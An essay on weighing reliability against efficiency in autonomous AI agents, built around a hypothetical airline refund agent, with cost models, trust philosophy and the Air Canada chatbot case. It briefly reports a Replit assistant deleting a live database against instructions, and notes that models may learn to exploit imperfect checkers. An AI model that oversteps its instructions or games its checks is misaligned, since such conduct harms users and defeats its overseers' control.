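Suppose a pharmacy uses two agents to deliver medicine. By six o'clock, a driverless van has to bring the package to a station, where a small pavement robot will collect it and take it to the patient's door. At half past five, the van gets an alert that the city has closed a bridge to vehicles, so it cannot reach the station in time.

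If each agent only intends to do its part as long as the other does, the van has no reason to keep pursuing a goal it has found to be impossible. It drives off to its next job, and the robot waits at the station. Even if the bridge is open, the van may be a few minutes late, and the robot may wrongly conclude that the van has given up, and leave just before it arrives.

The theory prevents this by defining a stronger kind of commitment. It relies on mutual belief, which means that both agents believe something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. ("Belief" and "goal" here can simply be stored states that a program acts on.) Let *p* be the handover at the station by six. The van and the robot are jointly committed to *p* if:

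- they mutually believe that *p* has not happened yet;
- they mutually believe that both have *p* as a goal;
- they mutually believe that each has *p* as at least a "weak goal", and this lasts until they mutually believe that *p* has happened, that it never will, or that the reason for it has gone.

An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it is still pursuing *p*, or if it has found that *p* is achieved or impossible and is trying to make that mutually believed. When the van learns about the bridge, it gives up *p*. But the robot does not know yet, so the van takes on a new goal of making it mutually believed that *p* is impossible, normally by sending a message and getting a reply. The robot may not leave merely because it suspects that the van has given up. It can wait because the van is committed to telling it.

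The message makes recovery possible because both agents now know that the station plan has failed, and the pharmacy still wants the patient to have the medicine tonight. The robot can cross the bridge on the footway and meet the van on the other side. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the van has detected a fault, its message limits the effects, and the new meeting place restores correct service. However, the theory guarantees only the message, not the new plan.

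Levesque and colleagues also assume that the agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. Over an unreliable radio link they can't, because the agent that sends the last message never knows whether it arrived. The theory offers a practical way round this by allowing for an expiry date. If the two agents agree in advance to abandon the handover at 6:15, each can tell when to stop by checking a clock.

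The theory of SharedPlans is more useful for understanding replanning. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, say that a group with a collaborative plan needs a mutually believed recipe, which may be incomplete, and a plan for each part of the work. The group's members must also intend that the whole action succeeds and that the others manage their parts. In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner together. Kate intends *to* make the appetiser, and intends *that* Dan be able to make the lasagne. The second intention rules out taking a pan that Dan needs, and gives her a reason to warn him if she notices a conflict.

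When the van fails in the delivery example, the plan becomes incomplete again, as if nobody had yet decided how to get the package to the robot. Both agents still intend that the medicine arrives, so both have reason to look for another route or hire a courier.

SharedPlans does not always require an agent to report a failure. An agent reports one if it believes that doing so will help the group succeed, and it can even leave without telling the group unless another of its intentions prevents this. Grosz and Kraus call the rule in joint intentions "strong and rigid". That rigidity helps dependability because the pharmacy can test whether the van always sends a message. If the van decides case by case, its decision depends on its beliefs, and the failure may lie in those beliefs.

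Such theories have guided working systems. Jennings used a version of joint intentions in software for managing electricity transport. According to Grosz and Kraus, that system showed that explicit models of cooperation are useful when agents have incomplete information and events are unpredictable.

### People and agents in mixed groups

A duty to report everything is less suitable when the recipient is a person. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, study "mixed-agent groups", in which software works alongside people. AI researchers traditionally designed an agent to act, observe the result, update its beliefs and decide what to do next. They treated people as part of the agent's environment. In a mixed group, the agent also needs a model of what people believe and how they make decisions. Such a group is not always a team, since a driverless car has to coordinate with pedestrians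 even though they do not share its destination.

Messages use up people's attention. Gal and Grosz give the example of a driver-assistance system that detects traffic on a route the driver might take to stop at a pharmacy. If the driver isn't planning to stop there, an alert about the traffic is a needless interruption. They also describe an algorithm by Ofra Amir and colleagues that selects the information most relevant to each team member. In a laboratory study, the algorithm increased productivity and reduced perceived workload compared with standard approaches.

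Updating an agent can also cause problems, because the new version may be more accurate on average but make mistakes in cases where a particular user had learned to rely on it. Gal and Grosz report that Jonathan Martinez and colleagues reduced this problem by tailoring updates to individual users, which made the predictions more accurate and more consistent with what users expected.

Gal and Grosz also cite studies in which methods designed to complement human abilities outperformed both people and computers working alone. They conclude that designers have to build in the capacity for collaboration from the start because they cannot add it later. If an airline buys a finished refund agent and only then asks how clerks will take over its cases, it may find that the agent keeps no usable record of its actions.

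### High automation with high human control

The usual scales of autonomy imply that people must give up control as machines do more. In Sheridan and Verplank's widely cited 1978 scale, the computer offers no help at level 1 and ignores the human at level 10. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the single scale with two, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that designers should usually aim for a high level of both. A surgical robot, for example, automates a good deal and also lets the surgeon make more precise incisions.

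Shneiderman allows exceptions in which either the computer or the person should have full control. An airbag has to act before anyone could approve it, so it needs full computer control and very thorough testing. Playing the piano calls for full human control because people want to do it themselves. Too much of either kind of control can be dangerous. The designers of MCAS, an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX, believed it could not fail. They left it out of the manual, and nobody trained the pilots to override it. Too much human control allows deadly mistakes, which is why some railways have systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast.

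The two scales are easiest to separate when the person and the machine control different things, as when a photographer chooses the picture and the camera sets the focus. They are harder to separate for the refund agent. A clerk can set its payment limit, decide which claims it may handle and switch it off, but cannot also decide thousands of claims a day. Giving the clerk more control over any single claim still means automating less of it.

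Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates, and criticises Johnson and colleagues by name, because he thinks designers should make human responsibility clear. In practice, the two approaches differ less than this criticism suggests. The virtual arm that turned red would suit Shneiderman's approach well, since it helped the operator control a complicated machine. But the word "teammate" could matter after a wrong refund, if the airline used it to blame the software for a decision the airline had authorised.

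Shneiderman also says that most consumers, doctors and pilots are not interested in computer autonomy but want reliable, safe and trustworthy systems that dramatically increase their performance. This resembles the claim that users rank reliability above efficiency, but Shneiderman cites no survey, and higher performance may well include efficiency.

### Whether a good fit is seamless

One objection to judging a system by its fit with human work is that a smooth fit can hide what people need to see. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can hold the aircraft level for some time. The crew may notice nothing until the autopilot reaches its limit and hands over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Bainbridge advised against machines whose performance declines gradually, and wrote that "automatic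 systems should fail obviously". A display that works perfectly in normal conditions can also hide the start of abnormal ones.

Proponents reply that a system that hides its limits does not fit human work well, however smooth it feels. Shneiderman quotes an IBM guideline that "imperceptible AI is not ethical AI". Johnson and colleagues use the word "seamlessly" to mean that operators could take a larger part in a difficult walk without a major change of mode. The operators could still see what the robot was doing and where its arm could not reach.

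How much an agent should show depends on who is looking. A passenger needs to know that software made the decision and how to reach a person. The clerk needs to see which fare rule the agent applied, what it has already paid, and whether the claim is one it can handle. Neither needs an alert every time the booking database is slow. Bainbridge made the same point about control rooms, where too many flashing red lights confuse operators.

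## The view that capability and efficiency come first

Some developers and economists think any judgement of an autonomous system should start with why it was bought. An airline, for example, buys a refund agent because its clerks cannot keep up with the claims or because clerks are expensive. A system that never errs but does very little is useless, like an air traffic controller that grounds every aircraft. On this view, failures should be weighed against the work a system gets done, and the best way to reduce them is usually to build a more capable system.

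Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, holds a version of this view but admits its limits. Kahn (2025) reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment* that Benioff thinks agents make people much more productive but are not reliable enough to automate whole jobs. In Quartz's *Marc Benioff says AI might even replace him one day*, he put the accuracy of Salesforce's models at about 93% and added, "You'll never see me saying that we're at 100 percent."

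Ethan Mollick, who teaches at a business school, explains in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* why a system that often fails can still be worth using. If a person needs *H* hours to do a task, and *T* hours to instruct the AI, wait for it and check its work, delegating the task saves *pH* − *T* hours on average. Here *p* is the probability that the AI's work is good enough; when it isn't, the person does the task. Mollick takes his figures from GDPval, an OpenAI study in which experts needed seven hours for a typical task and about an hour to check the AI's version. GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time. Mollick puts the average saving at three hours, which implies that *T* is about two hours. With the same *T* and *p*, delegating a task that takes a person less than 2.8 hours would waste time on average.

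Capability also matters because better models fail less. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, applies this to the harness, the software that developers build around a model to give it tools, instructions and checks. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown says that "the ideal harness is no harness" and expects much of what developers now build to be "washed away by scale". This has happened before, to the elaborate programs that developers wrote to make a model reason by calling it many times. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did the same job without those programs. McAteer (2026) writes in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that models "keep absorbing the harness into their weights".

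This is a good reason not to spend a year compensating for a weakness that the next model may not have, but it does little to justify removing the $500 limit on the refund agent's payments, because that limit does not depend on the model. Brown also points out that a robot cannot undo breaking something, and does not object to simulating the action first.

### The cost of waiting

Holding back a new system does harm if people have to use a worse one in the meantime. Driving is the clearest case. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who had been looking at Waymo's crash data, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that more than 100 people die on American roads every day and described driverless cars as "a public health breakthrough". Slotkin compares the situation to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that they can't justify giving anyone a placebo.

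Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the comparison and remarks that Slotkin's essay sounds "like it was paid for by Waymo". That suspicion is little reason to dismiss the safety claim, since IIHS also found far fewer injury crashes. The comparison to a randomized medical trial has a weakness, though, because pedestrians never agreed to share the road with Waymo's cars, and nobody assigned the cars to streets at random.

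*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, a 2017 report from the American research institute RAND, estimates how many deaths could result from delaying autonomous cars. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070 compared with a future without them. In some scenarios, waiting until the cars are nearly perfect leads to more than half a million additional deaths. Waiting would lead to far fewer additional deaths if developers could improve the cars as quickly in simulators and on test tracks as by driving them among the public.

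The argument also needs evidence that the new system is better. *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (Axios, May 2026) reported on a letter calling for states to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules based on evidence, and for standard federal data reporting from every driverless-car company. Without that data, nobody can tell which companies deserve faster approval. Delay does much less harm when the existing service is already very good. An airline that waits two years for new flight-control software, for example, keeps flying aircraft whose old software almost never causes a crash.

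### When the cheaper agent is the better choice

A simple model shows how to weigh efficiency against reliability. Let *c* be the cost of running an agent on one task, *p* the probability that it succeeds and *L* the loss if it fails. The expected cost per task is:

*c* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose agent A costs $1 per claim and gets 90% of claims right, while agent B costs $5 and gets 99% right. If each error costs *L* dollars, the expected cost per claim is 1 + 0.10*L* for A and 5 + 0.01*L* for B. These are equal when 0.09*L* = 4, so A is the better choice if an error costs less than about $44, and B is better if it costs more.

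| What a failure costs the airline | Agent A | Agent B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, for a clerk to correct a letter | $2.00 | $5.10 | A |
| $44.44 | $5.44 | $5.44 | Neither |
| $500, for a refund it did not owe | $51.00 | $10.00 | B |

The threshold is the difference in running cost divided by the difference in success rate. If B's price falls to $2, the threshold falls to about $11, so cheaper computation strengthens the case for the more reliable agent.

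Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use a fuller version of this model that also puts a price on waiting and on declining to answer. They compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on hard mathematics questions. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question but made far fewer mistakes. They were worth the extra money once a mistake cost more than $0.20 (or $0.01, a figure also given in the paper). Most mistakes at work cost far more than either amount, so the researchers advise firms to use the most powerful model available. Their argument about efficiency therefore supports paying for accuracy. The advice is weaker when time is expensive. If each minute of waiting costs $10, reasoning models are worth the extra money only when a mistake costs more than $10 or $100 (the paper gives both).

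The same reasoning applies to the harness, the software around a model. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calculates how much a wrongly accepted result must cost to justify a more expensive harness. This break-even cost can be negative, which means that the extra tasks the harness completes justify its expense even if wrong results do no harm.

The airline could also keep agent A and have a clerk check its decisions. If a check costs $3 and catches nine errors in ten, and correcting each one costs $10, the expected cost is 4.90 + 0.01*L*, which is ten cents less than B whatever a failure costs. If the check costs $3.20 instead, B is ten cents cheaper. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar sensitivity in a more general model, where a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can abruptly switch the best choice between doing the task by hand, delegating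 it with checks and delegating it without them. Whether efficiency or reliability comes first therefore depends on the stakes and on the cost of checking.

### Whether greater capability makes reliability redundant

If models keep improving, *p* may get so close to 1 that nobody needs to study reliability separately. The disagreement about AI and jobs is partly about whether this will happen. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one camp expects continued jumps in capability and fairly seamless adoption, while another expects brittleness and errors to slow adoption.

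Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) answer the objection in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Below 100%, one agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks that people can identify, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time.

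The difference can be worth more than a large gain in accuracy. Suppose two agents each cost $1 per claim and get 90% of claims right, and each failure costs $200. The first gets every bereavement claim wrong and everything else right, while the second fails at random. Under the simple model, both have an expected cost of $21 per claim. But if the airline uses the first agent and sends the bereavement claims, a tenth of the total, to a clerk who costs $15 per claim and gets 3% of them wrong, the average cost falls to $3 per claim. Agent B, with 99% accuracy, would cost $7.

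*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, says that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of their failures stopped mattering. That range is a judgement, and the right figure surely depends on the number of tasks and the harm from each failure. At 99.9%, an airline with a million claims a year would still get 1,000 wrong. The post allows a "discount" for tools whose output a person reviews, as in Mollick's example, where an expert checks everything.

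### What an average conceals

The cost model treats *p* as a known number, but *p* can vary a great deal for the same AI model. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) argues that a success rate applies to a whole configuration, including the task, settings and method of checking. In its tests, turning on reasoning for one model raised its success rate from 17% to 67%. In another test, changing only the output length limit took the result from 1 success in 48 attempts to 32 in 62. If agent A gets only 80% of the airline's real claims right, the threshold at which B becomes the better choice drops from $44 to $21.

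The result also depends on what counts as a success. *Vero* (2026) tested whether AI agents can build entire software projects with proofs that the code meets its specifications. The two weakest set-ups cost the least per specification, about $0.50, because they proved the easy ones. But the expensive agent was two to four times cheaper per completed project. The airline might likewise find that A costs less than B per closed claim but more per passenger who never has to call back.

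*L* usually counts only the loss to whoever is doing the calculation. Zellinger and Thomson estimate that a wrong medical diagnosis costs about $333, which is the average malpractice payout multiplied by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. A patient who is harmed but never sues adds nothing to that figure. The incentive is worse with the refund agent, because the airline keeps the money if the agent wrongly denies a claim and the passenger gives up. An airline that minimised only its own costs might prefer an agent that makes this mistake often. Penalties and tribunal orders, like the one against Air Canada, shift some of the loss back to the company that caused it.

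An average also hides rare disasters. Suppose one agent loses $20 on every tenth claim, while another works perfectly except that a fraudster uses it to steal $2 million once in a million claims. Both lose $2 per claim on average. A large airline could absorb either loss, but the theft might bankrupt a small one. Testing is also unlikely to reveal the second problem, because it would take about three million claims without a theft to show that the rate is below one in a million. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason and treat it as a separate constraint. They mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

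*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that these gaps will grow. In its model, the cost of automating work falls quickly while the cost of checking that work rises, because checking requires scarce experts and the results of longer tasks take longer to appear. Firms then have a strong incentive to deploy agents without checking their work, and hidden risks accumulate.

### Turning computation into reliability

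Some checks don't need an expert, so the airline can use more computation to make agent A's results more reliable. Suppose a second program reviews each of A's decisions for $0.50. It approves every correct decision but also one wrong decision in five, and A tries again whenever the program rejects its answer. Out of 100 attempts, the program approves 90 correct decisions and 2 wrong ones. The airline then gets 97.8% of claims right at an average cost of $1.63 per claim, and agent B is worth its price only if a failure costs more than about $287.

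Agents can also vote on each step of a task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets 1% of moves wrong will probably fail within the first few hundred. The researchers gave each move to a fresh call to a small, cheap model and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead. They threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system made every move correctly. By their analysis, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. Voting adds less to the running time than to the cost, because the votes on a step can run at the same time.

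The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers gave the model the strategy in advance, each step had one correct answer, and the model usually found it. Its errors also seemed largely independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

On other tasks, attempts tend to share the same errors, and repetition helps much less. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined an older model, Llama 3 8B, on a set of mathematics problems. With enough attempts, the model produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote picked the right answer for only about 43%. AI judges have a similar problem. On a related test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Iyengar shows that, however many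 attempts the system makes, its success rate cannot exceed the share of approved answers that are correct. In the refund example that limit is 97.8%, and reaching it requires each new attempt to have a 90% chance of success regardless of earlier failures. Zellinger and Thomson criticise this assumption because a model that gets a question wrong once may well get it wrong again. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) adds that models trained with an imperfect checker may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of solving the task.

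The refund agent's outdated bereavement rule would cause shared errors too. The agent could process the same claim a hundred times and approve it every time, and a second program using the same copy of the rules would also approve it.

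## The view that only people and institutions can be trusted

If the refund agent pays a hundred passengers under an outdated rule and the airline then demands the money back, the passengers will be angry with the airline, not the software. Some philosophers think this is the right reaction. They hold that a passenger can rely on the refund agent, as people rely on a lift, but can trust only the people and institutions that answer for it.

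1. Trust differs from reliance. If something we merely rely on fails, it disappoints us. If someone we trust fails us, that person may have betrayed us.
2. Only something capable of goodwill or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Present machines are capable of neither.
4. Nobody can therefore trust a machine in the full sense, and "trustworthy AI" is a category mistake, like "an honest bridge".

### Reliance and betrayal

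The distinction in the first step comes from Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which defines trust, as a first approximation, as accepting vulnerability to another person's "possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. The philosopher Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill.

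People can keep relying on something after they stop trusting it. Baier imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to shop still buy there, but they now rely on security guards to frighten off poisoners. They may also rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit while trusting him to care whether they are harmed. By this standard, the "accepted dependence" that Avižienis and colleagues call trust is often only reliance.

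Trustworthiness requires more than goodwill. Baier treats trust as letting someone look after a thing we value, with some discretion over how to do it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even with a kind motive, because the decision goes beyond that discretion. This part of the account applies to software more easily than the part about goodwill. An agent that cancels a passenger's onward flight while processing a refund has also gone beyond what the passenger entrusted to it.

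### Ryan's case against "trustworthy AI"

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the distinction to AI. It criticises guidelines from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which called for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations around it. Ryan compares three accounts of trust. In all three, one party has confidence in another, believes it is competent and is vulnerable to what it does. The accounts differ over the other party's motive.

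| Account of trust | What the trusting person expects | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The other party will probably do it, whatever its motive | AI qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | The other party will do it out of goodwill, and because someone is counting on it | AI fails, because nothing matters to it |
| Normative | The other party will do it because it ought to, and will deserve blame if it does not | AI fails, because it cannot bear responsibility |

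Since software passes the rational test, Ryan has to show that the test is not about trust. One of Ryan's examples is a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. The example fits how people talk about each other, but an engineer could still answer that "trustworthy" in a specification was only ever supposed to mean a well-supported prediction.

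Of the other two tests, the one about responsibility excludes AI more firmly than the one about caring. Whether a machine could care about anyone depends partly on unsettled questions about machine minds, and Ryan limits the claim to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Today's language models handle a much wider range of tasks and readily apologise for their mistakes, although Ryan would regard the apologies as imitation. Responsibility depends less on what happens inside the machine. The refund agent has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose, so if the airline could pass the blame to it, nobody would be left to put things right.

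Ryan fears that talk of "trustworthy AI" encourages companies to do this, and would replace the phrase with "reliable AI". *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) makes the same proposal for medicine, and adds that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's expert group, had suggested that AI is not a proper object of trust.

### Obligations without goodwill

One obvious reply is that people often say they trust bridges, cars and institutions. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a sequel to the paper on medical AI, answers that the problem is AI's inability to act out of concern for a patient or to have obligations towards one, not simply that AI isn't human.

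Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, dispute the part about obligations. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that anything with a function has something it ought to do. A heart ought to pump blood, and a satnav ought to map an accurate route. They use an example from Katherine Hawley to explain how trustworthiness goes beyond reliability. If a colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day, you can predict he will bring them tomorrow, but you have no right to complain if he doesn't. But you have grounds for complaint when a system fails to do what it is for, and Kelp and Simion suggest that this may be all that betrayal requires.

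The weak point is the word "ought". A heart that stops has malfunctioned, but it has not wronged anyone. If an airline rejects a passenger's valid claim, the passenger has been wronged, and the complaint is against the airline. Writing the function down as a contract does not change this. If the airline promises that its agent will pay every valid claim within seven days, passengers have a right to expect payment because the airline made the promise.

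Critics of Kelp and Simion also object that if the function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, it could fulfil that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would then be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. That is consistent, but it gives whoever sets the function a great deal of power. If an airline designed its agent to pay out as little as possible, the agent would fulfil its function by rejecting valid claims.

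Kelp and Simion also make a practical argument. Some AI systems diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors, and patients who don't trust those systems may refuse to rely on them. This is a good reason to help patients judge the systems accurately, but a weaker reason to call the systems trustworthy, since the error rates and a doctor who takes responsibility for the result might persuade a patient just as well.

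### Trust in the whole network

Other philosophers keep the word "trustworthy" but apply it to something larger than the software. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) treats trustworthiness as a property of a network in which people still play a fundamental role. Ryan might accept much of this, because Ryan does not object to trust in a company. In Ryan's example, eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms but trust eBay, or the people who work there. Philosophers disagree about whether trust in an organisation is more than trust in its members.

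A network account needs a way to combine assessments of the network's parts. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, divide the network into the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the social and legal system around it. They ask whether a technically reliable system could be trustworthy if its makers took no responsibility for users and no institution held them to account. They rank the qualities that matter and set a minimum for each, rather than using a weighted sum, which would let a high enough accuracy score offset the makers' irresponsible conduct. An airline that fell below the minimum for responsible conduct therefore could not make up for it by buying a better model.

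Kelp and Simion argue, against an earlier version of the network account, that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every part works well and everyone means well. For example, the refund agent might be accurate and the clerks conscientious, while passengers without a smartphone have no way to submit a claim. Any set of minimum standards therefore needs at least one standard for the results of the network as a whole.

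### Being a candidate for trust

More recent work separates the question of whether something can be a candidate for trust from the question of whether it is trustworthy. Tallant (2025), in *Untrustworthiness*, argues that some things are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. *Trustability and Trustworthiness*, which Tallant wrote with a colleague, calls the property these things lack "trustability". The colleague explained in a comment to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that the paper uses the distinction to work out when AI systems are genuine candidates for human trust.

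Only something that is a candidate for trust can be untrustworthy. A con artist is a candidate who does not deserve trust, whereas a stapler that jams is just broken. If the refund agent is like the stapler, calling a bad agent untrustworthy is as much a mistake as calling a good one trustworthy. This distinction makes the category-mistake argument more precise, but whether AI is a candidate for trust still depends on whether trust requires goodwill, responsibility or only a function.

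Much of the dispute is about the word "trustworthy". An engineer who replaced it with "reliable" throughout a test plan would run the same tests. The choice of word matters after a failure, when somebody has to explain what happened and pay for the damage.

### What the operator owes

If passengers should trust the airline rather than its agent, the airline's own conduct must be trustworthy too. It should tell passengers about its agent's mistakes, accept liability for them and offer a way to get them corrected.

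Suppose two airlines each receive 100,000 valid claims. The first uses an agent that wrongly rejects 0.5% of them, and the airline ignores complaints, so 500 passengers are never paid. The second uses an agent that wrongly rejects 2%, but the airline finds and corrects nine in ten of those errors, so only 200 passengers are never paid. The second airline provides the better service despite its less reliable agent, although it delays payment to 1,800 passengers. If the first agent's error rate fell to 0.1%, only 100 of its passengers would go unpaid, and the first airline would provide the better service.

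Even then, passengers would have reason to be wary of the first airline. They know its error rate only if it reports that rate honestly, so an evasive operator weakens the evidence for reliability as well as the chance of redress. Driverless cars already have this problem, since Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case about the chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares, the airline argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It argued this even though an employee had admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website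 and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

The tribunal did not need a theory of trust to reach this result, and its small-claims decision does not bind other courts. But the decision gave Moffatt one party to hold responsible, and a customer cannot reasonably be expected to work out whether the mistake began with the airline, a software supplier or an outdated file.

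Trust in an autonomous system may involve many parties. *Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021), a report on a workshop that researchers from Lancaster and Nottingham held with 22 experts, describes trust as a "distributed concern". One participant, a chief technology officer, described a recommendation system whose trust relationships involved the online marketplaces that used it and their buyers and sellers. Others discussed drones, where the public, regulators, makers and operators all worry about a crash but have different duties to prevent one. Sixteen of the 22 experts came from universities, so the workshop is better evidence of how specialists see the problem than of what the public wants. A company can also use the number of responsible parties as an excuse to avoid taking responsibility itself.

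Liability fits some accounts of trust better than others. An airline that pays refunds only because it fears a tribunal resembles Ryan's sexist employer, and Baier would say that its passengers rely on it but don't trust it. On the normative account, being answerable is part of what makes a party trustworthy. Even if passengers care only about being paid, the airline's motive matters, because fear of a tribunal works only for mistakes that passengers discover and pursue. An airline with some goodwill would also write to passengers who never noticed that it owed them money.

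### The case against full autonomy

People can fairly be held responsible for a system only if they have some control over it. Ryan discusses the philosopher Matthias, who argues that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to take responsibility for everything it does. Ryan replies that companies should bear the responsibility anyway, and that it would be good if this made them more cautious.

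Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would stop the problem earlier, mainly because of the risks to people. They set out five levels of AI agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, where the refund agent belongs, people decide which functions exist, and the model decides which to use, when and how. They oppose developing agents at the fifth level, where the model writes and runs new code beyond any constraints that people set in advance.

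Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research on agents and considered how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for users. But errors can build on each other over more steps, and an agent that writes its own code can create security holes that its developers did not foresee. The researchers found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

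According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy say it could help researchers understand human intelligence and compensate for human error. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control even over a system with general human abilities.

A more practical reply is that writing code is a poor test for which agents to ban. A coding agent running its own programs in a sealed test environment can do little damage, while a refund agent with a fixed set of functions and no payment limit could empty the airline's account. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn about an agent that drains a bank account. If the sealed environment counts as a constraint set in advance, their ban would not cover the coding agent, but it would also miss most of the agents that companies want to build.

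Their broader claim, that risks to people increase as people give up control, also needs to be weighed against how people perform when they keep control. Waymo's crash record suggests that handing over control has reduced harm on the streets where its cars drive, even if the cars sometimes fail in ways that a human driver would not. That record doesn't refute the case against the fifth level, because Waymo's cars don't rewrite their own software on the road.

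## Do users put reliability above efficiency?

An airline can tell what passengers put first in a refund agent only by seeing which one they choose when one is faster and another is more accurate. Why they first use an agent, whether they come back and what they complain about are weaker evidence. Passengers may try the agent because it is quick, having assumed that it works, and they may return because the telephone line has an hour's queue. They complain about whatever is going wrong, which may not be what they value most. Few complain about plane crashes, for example, because crashes are rare, even though passengers value safety highly.

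A user who picks the more reliable agent doesn't necessarily put reliability above efficiency, because that agent may also take less time on average. Suppose agent A answers in 1 minute but gets one claim in five wrong, and each mistake means an hour on the telephone for the passenger. Agent B takes 10 minutes and gets one claim in a hundred wrong. The average time is 1 + 0.2 × 60 = 13 minutes for A and 10 + 0.01 × 60 = 10.6 minutes for B, so a passenger who cares only about time would pick B. If B took 20 minutes, its average would be 20.6 minutes, and a passenger who still picked it would be accepting an extra 7.6 minutes per claim for reliability.

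Everyone has a limit on how much efficiency they will give up for reliability, since nobody would wait a year to avoid one mistake in a thousand. It is therefore more useful to ask how much speed or money people will give up, and when.

### Why people adopt agents

Most organisations that deploy AI agents do it for efficiency. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. The main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or a pilot. Asked why they built the agent, 80% cited higher productivity, 72% cited fewer hours of human work, and only 12% cited reducing risk.

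Yet 66% allowed their agents minutes or longer to respond. In interviews, teams whose agents took minutes said that this was still ten times faster than a person doing the same job, and 15 of the 20 systems could work in the background while their users did something else. Teams building voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation, found delay their hardest problem. Most of the others would gain nothing from a response a few seconds faster, so accepting slow responses sacrifices little and need not mean that they care little about speed.

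Pan and colleagues also report that reliability is the top development challenge, but the survey evidence for this is weak. Of the 29 respondents who ranked their challenges, 11 (38%) put "core technical performance" first. That category covers reliability and robustness but also response time, scalability and limits on computing resources, so some of the 11 may have been thinking of efficiency. People can also find reliability the hardest thing to achieve without valuing it most.

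The way the teams built their agents is better evidence. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and interviewed teams said they deliberately restricted its autonomy to keep it reliable. Each intervention takes some of the labour that the agent was meant to save, so these teams gave up efficiency for reliability. But the builders made that choice, and although about half of the systems serve the company's own employees, the survey did not ask those employees what they would have chosen. Pan and colleagues also recruited largely through their professional networks and events linked to Berkeley, so the respondents may not be typical even of builders.

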